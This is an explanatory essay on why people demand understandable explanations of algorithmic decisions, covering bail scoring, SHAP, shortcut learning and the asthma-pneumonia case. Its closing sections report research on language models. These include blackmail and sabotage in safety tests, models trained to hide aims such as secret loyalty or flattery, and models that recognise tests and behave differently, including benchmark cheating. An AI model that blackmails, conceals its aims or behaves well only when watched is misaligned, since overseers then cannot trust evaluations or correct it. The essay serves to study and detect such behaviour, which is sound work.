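# Why people demand understandable explanations of algorithmic decisions: checking correctness, matching human values and keeping people in control

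## What it means to explain an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person made by a computer system, or by a human relying on its output. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to rank patients for treatment, tax authorities to choose which returns to audit, and courts to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Often the result comes with no explanation, or with one that the people affected cannot understand. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Lawyers, philosophers and legislators joined them later, and these groups still disagree about what kind of explanation people should get and whether they need one.

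A decision is still algorithmic when a person makes the final choice. Most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which an official can follow or ignore, but as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, the resulting decisions are no less consequential. Canadian federal rules also cover these decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* classes a decision as partially automated whenever a system gives a score, a summary or a recommendation to an officer who then decides. The rules apply to simple rule-based software as well as machine learning (software that works out its own rules from past cases), provided that it replaces or assists somebody's judgment. They don't apply to a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation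 plainly sets that age.

This example uses an invented bail court tool that is much simpler than the risk assessment tools real courts use. It adds 2 points for every court date a defendant has missed, 1 point for a pending charge and 2 points for being under 23. It flags anyone with 4 points or more as a risk. A 21-year-old comes before the judge with one missed date and a pending charge, so the tool gives him 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points and flags him. The judge sees the flag and has to decide whether to release him.

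### Why a system can be opaque

Anyone who can add can follow this tool if the court shows them the table of points. A system is opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they understand. This can happen because the system is too complex. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and Weld (2018) notes in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that a complete trace of a single prediction by a large network would be far too complicated for anyone to understand. Secrecy can also make a system opaque. A company may treat its formula as a trade secret, and a tax authority may hide its audit rule so that cheats cannot work around it. Even the simple bail tool would be opaque to the defendant if the court kept its points table secret.

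Whether an explanation is understandable also depends a good deal on the reader. A formula that a statistician understands at a glance may mean nothing to a judge, let alone to a 21-year-old who has just spent the night in a cell.

### Disclosure, explanation and justification

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing a program's source code achieves less than people expect. Non-experts cannot read the code, and even experts often struggle to predict from it what the program will do. Machine learning adds to the problem because the code contains only the method for learning from data. The rule that decides cases comes from the data, so a reviewer could read every line of code and learn very little about why an applicant was rejected.

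Publishing the rule does not show whether the office applied it. The young man could read the points table and still not know whether the clerk had typed in his record or another man's. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic and software-testing techniques that an agency could use to prove it applied its announced rule consistently. They add that such a proof would not show that the rule was a good one.

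Disclosure makes information available, while an explanation gives the reason the system produced this output and not another. In the young man's case, the explanation is that he has 5 points, the limit is 4, and the points came from particular entries. A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or acceptable, whether or not anyone used those reasons to reach it. The court might tell him that younger defendants miss more hearings and that the legislature has approved the use of age. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, makes the same distinction.

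People who receive an unfavorable decision usually want both an explanation and a justification. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a bank explains to a loan applicant that her income is below the level required for the monthly payments. She may reasonably ask who chose that level and why. The bank justifies it by replying that its credit policy exists to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot afford. She might accept this justification even though she still has no loan.

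A justification can also hide the real reason for a decision. The same authors imagine an employer whose software rejects every candidate from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The employer says it wants to support the local economy, but it actually uses the address to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. An outsider who hears only the justification cannot tell that it is false. Finding the real reason requires evidence of how the decision was made, and someone must have kept that evidence. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was not recorded.

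### Kinds of explanation

The most direct way to get an explanation is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow as it stands, such as the bail tool. For less obvious cases, Weld suggests that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output. Formulas that add up weighted inputs do well by this standard even when they are long. A program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable may give a weight to each of thousands of words, but a reader can still look up one word and see which way it shifts the result and by how much.

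When the model is too complex for this, or its owner keeps it closed, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation after the model has given its output. One well-known method is LIME. Suppose a bank's neural network has refused a loan. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with a little more income in one and one fewer default in another, and runs them all through the bank's model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the real application. The applicant sees this formula, in which recent defaults may count the most.

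However, the formula describes a stand-in that imitates the bank's model for applicants much like this one and may be quite wrong about others. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, and some explanations lack it altogether. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that cites an applicant's employment stability when the model never used it.

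Explanations also differ in what they tell people. A feature attribution states how much each input pushed the output up or down. For the young man it is 2 for the missed date, 1 for the pending charge and 2 for his age. Few models are such plain sums, and for the rest a method called SHAP supplies comparable numbers. It starts from the model's average output and divides the gap between that average and the case at hand among the inputs:

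f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the output for person x, φ₀ is the average output, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one input. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan application, where the average risk score is 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3, and a steady job subtracts 0.1. The applicant's risk score is therefore 0.8, which is over the bank's limit.

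The numbers depend on the starting point. The attribution of 2, 1 and 2 compares the young man with a defendant who has no points. If a quarter of all defendants were under 23, the average defendant would have half a point for age, and SHAP would attribute 1.5 points to his age instead of 2.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 1,200 euros a month and no defaults in the past year. In the bail case, the young man would score 3, and the tool would not flag him, if he had no missed date or if he were 23. Removing only the pending charge would lower his score to 4, and the tool would still flag him, even though the attribution gives that charge a point. Whether an attribution or a counterfactual is more useful depends on what the person wants to do with it.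 Martens and colleagues describe a rejected borrower who receives a list of the hundred most important inputs, when she only needed to know that another 200 dollars of income would have been enough.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Given the young man's file, such a model might write that he has missed a hearing, has another case pending and is young, and then recommend detention. This reads like an explanation and may be one, but the text alone does not show that those steps led to the recommendation.

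### Who wants explanations, and why

The bail tool shows why people want explanations. They want to check that the output is correct, since a missed court date on the defendant's record may be someone else's. They want to check that it fits human values, since age may be an unfair reason to keep anyone in jail. And they want to keep control of the decision, since a flag without reasons gives the defendant and the judge nothing to argue about.

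The importance of each of these depends on a person's role in the process. Developers want to find faults and improve the model. Decision-makers, such as the judge, want to know when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people get this right, and overreliance when they follow a system that is wrong. Decision-subjects, the people the decision is about, want to change the result. Reviewers, such as regulators, auditors and appeal courts, want to know whether the system complies with the law. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, matches groups to needs in largely the same way. An earlier paper, *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), stresses that people who care about the ethics of a system need assurances of fairness that go well beyond the technical quality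 of the software.

Decision-subjects may want either recourse or contestation. If the young man did miss the court date, he may want recourse, which means changing his situation to get a different decision next time. If the missed date was someone else's, he wants contestation, which means challenging the decision as mistaken so that the court corrects it. Advice on how to lower his score by next year wouldn't help him then, because his score should already be 3.

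A single credit refusal can call for several different explanations. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, the applicant learns that 100 euros more a month would get her the loan. The auditor learns which regulatory limit the application failed to meet. The developer sees how much each input contributed, along with a warning about the model's error rate among applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. One person's needs can also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model while learning to use it and later, when seeing a patient, wants to know what produced that patient's score.

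The institution that supplies the explanation has its own interests. A bank that tells applicants exactly how much income they lacked reveals a threshold it may prefer to keep private. It can also choose what to mention. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. All of that is true, but the bank doesn't mention that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

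### From expert systems to explainable AI

The first systems that explained themselves were the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules that specialists had helped write. The best known, Mycin, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Doctors could ask why it had not reached some other conclusion, and it would display the rules it had used. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) quotes one of these rules, which says that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. Mycin could display that rule but could not explain that the reason for it was a fungus in the local soil, because the program contained no information about the fungus.

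Users seem to have cared a great deal about explanations. In 1988, the researchers Johanna Moore and William Swartout cited a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic programs. Explaining decisions to physicians came first, and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. By then Swartout had built XPLAIN (1983), one of the first systems to treat justification as a separate task, which used background medical knowledge to support its recommendations. Researchers had come to see that listing the steps a program took was not enough, because the list could be accurate without telling the doctor what they wanted to know.

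Then expert systems fell out of favour, and most research on explaining them stopped. Mueller and colleagues call the two decades from the early 1990s the "Explainability Winter", although a few groups kept working, some of them on explaining the neural networks of the time. Interest revived in the mid-2010s, when machine learning had spread into important decisions and developers often could not say how their own systems worked. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on "explainable AI", or XAI, a name still in use.

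Mueller and colleagues wrote their history for that programme, and they warned the people working on it that the new methods might struggle to match even the explanations that researchers had judged inadequate in the early 1980s. Mycin's builders only had to turn hand-written rules into readable English, but a neural network has no such rules to display.

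## The case that explanations are needed to check correctness

Suppose the company behind the bail tool tests it on 1,000 past defendants and finds that it was right about 850 of them. If the people who come before the judge are much like those 1,000, she can expect the tool to be right about roughly 85 in every 100. But that figure is the same for every defendant, so it doesn't help her work out whether the tool is right about this young man.

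Explanations help people check correctness because a test only counts right answers. A model can reach right answers for reasons that will fail elsewhere, or that already fail for a few people without showing up in the average score. Anyone who can see the reasons can look for those failures before they do harm. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, addresses people who care only about results and think a reliable enough system needs no explanation. The results they care about depend on software, officials and appeals working together over years, and mistakes are harder to put right when nobody knows what caused them. Mistakes can also be hard to foresee, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway.

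A good test score can hide at least four kinds of error. Someone may have entered wrong data, the model may have learned a shortcut, its developers may have trained it to predict something other than what matters, or an institution may be using it on people unlike those in the test.

### Wrong input data

If the clerk enters another man's missed court date in the defendant's file, the bail tool adds up the points correctly but produces the wrong score. Such mistakes may account for some of the 15 failures in every 100, but testing doesn't show which files contain them. An explanation that lists the missed date as worth 2 points shows the defendant which entry to dispute. Real criminal risk scores also rely on records that can contain the same kind of mistake.

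Buijsman accepts that access to the data can be enough to correct errors of fact. If a decision used only three inputs, the person affected could check them all. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described a hospital model with 3,956 inputs for each patient, of which often fewer than 100 mattered to any one prediction. A patient looking for a mistake among them would need to know which inputs to check first.

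A readable model can also reveal problems that affect a whole dataset. In a second set of records, on pneumonia patients, the same researchers noticed an odd flat stretch in the graph of risk against heart rate. In those records, 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently considered that range normal and entered zero for any heart rate within it.

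### Shortcuts

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as a model's reliance on features that correlate with the right answer in its training data but have no causal connection to it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives known examples, including the make of an MRI scanner, a surgeon's pen marks on the skin, and chest drains, which doctors insert after finding the problem. Test data from the same hospitals contain the same scanners, marks and drains, so the shortcuts work there too and the model's score stays high.

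Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built an example of this problem by combining 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from an online collection that had both positive and negative cases. A classifier built on an existing medical image model reached 88.6% accuracy. It classified all the older images correctly but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-free test images from the online collection. The researchers then used a method that shows which parts of two images lead the model to treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the method highlighted text added to the images.

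They could have found the weakness without an explanation by scoring the two sources separately, but only if they had known about the sources and thought to compare them. Other researchers have found shortcuts this way. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined models that infer a tumour's molecular traits from tissue images. They found that accuracy on one trait varied substantially with the patient's other traits, which suggests that the models had learned the traits in combination.

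*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) similarly examined models that predict the outcome of UK employment tribunal claims from case texts. Annotators marked the claims whose text gave away the result, with phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed". All the standard models did much better on those claims, except one that processes single words and so cannot pick up a phrase.

A very high score can be a sign that a model's inputs already give away the answer. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), models scored between 92.5% and 97.5% with suitable inputs, and between 98.75% and 100% when the inputs included the laboratory values that define the disease. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) traces the high reported accuracy of many heart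 disease models to two survey items that reflect a diagnosis the patient already has.

All of these audits depended on someone guessing where the shortcut might be. Explanations can narrow the search. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by the regions a model seems to rely on. Reviewers who start with the suspicious groups find more of the model's errors than reviewers who pick images at random.

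### The wrong target: asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example in this debate dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical formula. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. On another set, of 14,199 patients, the neural networks led by only about 0.02.

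The project was also trying out a less accurate program that wrote its findings as rules people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who decided the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma died less often because they got faster and better care. They tend to notice trouble with their breathing and get help sooner, and because doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care.

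The records showed who died after the usual treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without it. More testing on the same records could not have revealed the difference. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so the test counted low-risk ratings for them as correct. In use, the model might have recommended sending asthma patients home, without the care that had kept such patients alive. Caruana adds that an insurer could properly use the same prediction to set aside money for future claims.

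The team set aside the neural network and used logistic regression instead. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried more about what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as safe to send home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of readable model:

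g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of dying, and g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. β₀ is the baseline risk, each fⱼ is a graph of how one input raises or lowers it, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model had 56 such terms and scored 0.857, slightly better than the less readable methods in the comparison. The asthma graph showed the old pattern, which an expert could remove by setting that term to zero. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and nobody in the 1990s had noticed.

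No patient came to harm, and nobody looked inside the original network. A weaker program had found the asthma pattern in the same data, so the team inferred that the network had learned it too. The pattern was discovered in a readable model, so the case provides little evidence about post hoc explanations. It does show that a dangerous error can improve a model's test score, and current medical models have a similar problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that hospital records contain many signs of what doctors already think. A doctor who orders an unplanned blood test is often worried about the patient, and a model that uses the order as an input may only be reproducing the doctor's judgment.

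### A population unlike the test data

A model can also fail because the cases change after testing. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that spots manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with pictures of sound products. It missed 4% of defects in the original test. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out fine grain, it missed 26%. Their explanations showed that part of the program's score came from fine grain in the background, which the new method had removed.

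A new test under the new conditions would reveal the drop and measure it far better than an explanation could. But the tester needs cases from the new setting whose outcomes are known. A court that borrows the bail tool from another county would have to wait months to see who turned up for their hearings. But if the court can see that a missed date is worth 2 points, it can ask straight away whether its own clerks count missed dates the same way.

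### A language model that passed its test

A more recent case involves a language model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one copy of a model to turn its internal numbers into a written description and another copy to rebuild the numbers from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description presumably carries.

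Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with a method that describes a model's internal state in words. In one safety test, the model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. It didn't, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the description of its internal state included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A pass is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere if it acts differently when a situation looks staged, and its output gave the testers no reason to suspect that this one did. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports similar signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, and in under 1% of real conversations.

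The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and nobody can check them directly against what the model represents. The researchers therefore changed the scenarios to see whether the descriptions changed too. When they made a scenario more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often, as they should if the method works. This is reasonable evidence that the safety test had a weakness, though it doesn't show how the model would have behaved in a real case.

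### Finding the cause in order to repair the system

An institution that finds an error also wants to stop it happening to the next person. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The fault was obvious, and an instruction to reply in English might have covered it up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the internal descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply began. This led them to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

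Correcting a model's behaviour without fixing the cause can make things worse, because the test stops detecting the problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop an older Claude model from choosing blackmail and sabotage in simulated dilemmas. Training it on dilemmas much like the test's eventually cut the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to about 1%, but separate audits showed no matching improvement. They concluded that the main cause was the original safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and gave the model no practice with software tools. Adding tools to that training reduced the bad behaviour substantially, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

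A less serious example shows the problem with finding a cause late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its chatbot began mentioning goblins and gremlins too often, which no evaluation had flagged. The company traced this to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. By then the next model was already in training and had the same problem, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it. Staff found the cause by comparing large numbers of outputs and rewards, so explanations of individual outputs are only one way to get the evidence that diagnosis needs.

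Knowing the cause doesn't always make the repair easy. Kauffmann and colleagues found that an image model's accuracy on photographs of trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they pasted a logo onto every picture. They removed the parts of the model that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%. Buijsman warns that such repairs can have unexpected effects because the parts of a network interact, and that developers often have little choice but to retrain with different data. Changing the data can also fail. Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the pneumonia records would not have solved the problem, presumably because the model could still have learned the pattern from related entries such as wheezing. He prefers to keep the input so that an expert can find and correct what the model learned from it.

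### What the checker needs to know

Explanations help people check correctness only if the checker can recognise a bad reason, and people in experiments often fail to do so. Caruana says nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule, but the team needed doctors to explain it. Without them, the team could not have told whether to delete the rule or trust it.

Even experts sometimes can't recognise the features a model uses. Models can predict a patient's race from medical images in which specialists see no sign of it, so an explanation that highlighted the relevant part of the scan might show them only ordinary tissue.

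An unfamiliar reason for a model's decision may be a discovery rather than a mistake. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* examined what a model had learned about hormone receptors in breast tumours. Most of it matched existing knowledge, but the model classed samples from one rare type of tumour as mainly receptor-negative, although earlier studies had found that type to be mostly positive. The researchers suspected that the model had been trained on too few examples of it. They also warned that people tend to notice and describe only what they already know, and a checker who does this would reject new findings along with mistakes.

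The pneumonia model's graph of risk by age has an unexplained jump at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or that the jump may be an accident of the data. They propose retraining the model on other patients to see whether the jump reappears. If it did, someone would still have to find out what was happening to patients at that age.

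## The case that explanations are needed to keep systems in line with human values

Suppose the clerk entered the right record, and defendants under 23 do miss more hearings. The bail tool has then made no mistake about the young man, but the judge may still object to jailing someone partly for being 21. She wants the court to treat defendants fairly as well as predict who will turn up, and the points table contains nothing about fairness.

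Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations are needed when a problem is incomplete, meaning that its written goal leaves out part of what people want. Developers train a system towards a goal they can measure, such as the share of predictions that come true. The people who use it also want it to be safe and fair, but they often cannot turn those wishes into a number for a computer to maximise or a tester to check. A system can then score well and still do the wrong thing, and raising its score won't fix a fault that the score doesn't measure. Someone who can see the system's reasons can compare them with the wishes that the written goal leaves out.

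Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A bail tool trained on 50 past defendants is less certain than one trained on 5,000, and a statistician can work out by how much. Nobody can calculate a margin of error for a consideration the developers never thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. They also point out that a lender may protect particular groups in its loan model and still miss a bias it hadn't considered.

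The case for explanations doesn't cover every system. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need explaining, and neither does aircraft collision avoidance, because either a bad result has no serious consequences or engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system despite its faults. Where researchers have formally defined fairness or privacy, they can test for it directly, and auditors can detect some discrimination from outcomes alone. The argument therefore applies only to the part of a goal that people can't yet write down, and its size varies from one decision to another.

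### Choices about the target, the inputs and the threshold

Developers settle some questions people care about while building a system, through choices that look purely technical. One such choice is the target, which is what the system predicts. The bail tool predicts missed court dates, so it treats a defendant who flees the state the same as one who misses court because his bus broke down. Its developers may have picked this target only because the court already recorded missed dates.

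Another choice is which inputs to allow. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many people would object to a system that relies on gender or ethnicity in a way that reinforces inequality, even if this made its predictions more accurate. Publishing the list of inputs lets people object to those on it, but doesn't show how a complex model combines them. A home address may contain much of the same information as a forbidden input. An explanation is more useful here because it can show that the address counted heavily against one applicant and prompt someone to ask why.

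The threshold is the probability at which the court detains a defendant, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a defendant will miss court if released. A false positive means detaining someone who would have come, and its harm is c_FP. A false negative means releasing someone who then misses court, and its harm is c_FN. This simple version assumes that correct decisions do no harm.

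Detention is a mistake only if the defendant would have come, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Release is a mistake only if he stays away, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and so

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the threshold for detention is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A defendant with a 60% chance of missing court would be jailed under the first threshold and released under the second, although the prediction is the same.

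An accuracy figure has one of these judgments built into it. If 100 defendants each have a 60% chance of missing court, a court that detains them all will be right in roughly 60 cases and wrong in 40, so detaining them all is more accurate than releasing them all. But if a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release, detaining everyone does 160 units of harm and releasing everyone does 60. The company that reported 85% accuracy for its tool counted both kinds of mistake equally, perhaps without meaning to.

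The formula also works in reverse. Suppose court records show that 20% of defendants with exactly 4 points miss their hearings, and the tool flags them. If the court detains everyone who is flagged, it detains people with a 20% chance of missing their hearings. That makes sense only if wrongful release is at least four times as bad as wrongful detention. A judge who believes wrongful detention is worse could follow the tool for years without noticing the conflict, even with the points table in front of her, because the table shows points rather than probabilities.

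This choice is easier to make explicit than the others, because a court can state the ratio it has in mind and set the threshold to match. Treating every wrongful detention as equally harmful is still a simplification, since one defendant may lose his job over a week in jail while another loses very little.

### Reasons people expect and accept

Some researchers want a system to reach the right answer for reasons people would expect, not just to let people inspect its reasons. Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure this property, which they called "importance alignment", in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*. They used a language task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Human annotators had written sentences to fool a model, then explained why the correct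 answer was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

For eight models, the researchers compared the words in these explanations with the words that had most influenced each model's output. They subtracted the match expected from an explanation written for a different example, so an alignment score of 0 meant no better than chance. BERT-base had the highest alignment score, 0.21, with an accuracy of 48.02%. ELECTRA-large was the most accurate model, at 58.06%, but its alignment score was only 0.07, which was not significantly above zero. Less accurate models didn't always align better, as the simplest model came last on both measures.

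All these models are long out of date, and the measure was crude because it counted only shared words and so missed synonyms. The researchers also calculated it on examples the models had got wrong. A second method that allowed for paraphrase gave lower scores, though BERT-base still ranked first. The experiment shows that a model can be accurate without its reasons matching those people expect. It does not show that a higher alignment score makes a model better to use.

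People can also expect a reason without accepting it. A defendant may fully expect a bail tool to count his neighbourhood against him and still think that it should not.

Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers should learn to build AI that reasons as its users would if they had enough time and information, and that reports this reasoning truthfully. They say some people and institutions may refuse to delegate important decisions to any other kind of AI, though they don't claim such systems are always best. To find out what people want, they surveyed 150 people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific and excluded 8 who had finished unusually fast or slowly.

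Participants read about three imaginary systems, all equally accurate. The first gave no accurate account of how it reached its output. The second gave an accurate account, but its reasoning could feel foreign to human ways of thinking. The third also gave an accurate account and reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. When asked whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the human-like system, 86.6% of participants said yes, though they needed to imagine only one. When the researchers offered 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose the human-like system for only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, eligibility for parole or bail, and choosing military targets. For software faults and card fraud, participants leaned towards the system with unfamiliar reasoning.

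To examine kidney allocation more closely, the survey asked participants to imagine running a hospital with more patients than kidneys, where some patients would probably die waiting and an AI system chose who received one whenever staff were short. Participants rated how desirable various qualities would be in this case and in a similar one about self-driving cars. Most called accuracy essential. More than a quarter also called it essential that the AI decide much as they would themselves, and about another quarter called this very desirable. Over half rated truthful explanations, easily understood explanations and the ability to adjust the system's reasoning as essential or very desirable.

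Participants also ranked six versions of the kidney system. Most put a human-like system that they could understand and modify first, and a human-like system that they could understand but not modify second. A machine-like system that they could understand and modify came third. Participants apparently valued familiar reasoning more than the power to change the system.

These are opinions about imaginary systems, and the wording may have influenced them, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more attractive words than "foreign". Respondents didn't have to give up any accuracy, and the researchers call the survey a proof of concept. Another part of the survey suggests that people care more about clarity than about similarity when a decision is serious. On a scale from 0 to 5, a clear explanation mattered 0.80 points more for trust in high-stakes uses than in low-stakes ones, while deciding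 as the user would mattered 0.37 points more.

People may not need a close match in any case. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which military medics were willing to let colleagues decide which casualties to treat first, even if those colleagues would accept more or less personal danger than the medics themselves would. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group. This suggests that people tolerate a range of reasons but rule out a few completely.

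### Looking for hidden aims in language models

No developer can list everything a general-purpose chatbot should do and avoid, so companies train it on examples and ratings and then watch how it behaves. The model may learn an aim that fits the examples but makes it behave differently in situations nobody tried. Researchers have begun to look for such aims, both in what models write and in the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer.

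Researchers who look for hidden aims in models need to test their methods on models whose aims they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

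The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

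The best tool, which didn't use the target model's internals, had a second AI model write many varied fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another successful tool built on a technique from 2025 that makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, on the theory that a model trained to withhold information in its replies may reveal it elsewhere. With a second model supplying the prompts, this tool reached 53.2%.

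These results count against the view that looking inside a model is the only way to find out what it is trying to do. However, they come from planted behaviours and from one fairly small investigator that sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. The planted behaviours also appeared in the models' ordinary output at least some of the time. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be much harder to catch from its output.

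### When a model recognises a test

Models now often recognise or suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute. This makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, although the figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result.

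Tests provide much weaker evidence about a model that often suspects it is being tested. Imagine a model that misbehaves half the time when it takes a situation to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, its chance of passing ten separate tests would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that a model was not of this kind. If it suspected 96% of tests, it would behave well in each one with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98 and pass all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A trustworthy model would also pass all ten, so the tests would barely distinguish the two.

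*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument. A model can behave differently in tests without being sure that it is being tested, as long as test prompts differ from real ones in some consistent way. It may react to that difference because of sloppy training or in pursuit of some aim, and its behaviour in the test won't show which. Such differences seem easy to pick up. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts by reading each model's internals, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

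It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a false description pushed the results the other way. By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* on the forum LessWrong, reported that adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of AI behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task and the author calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

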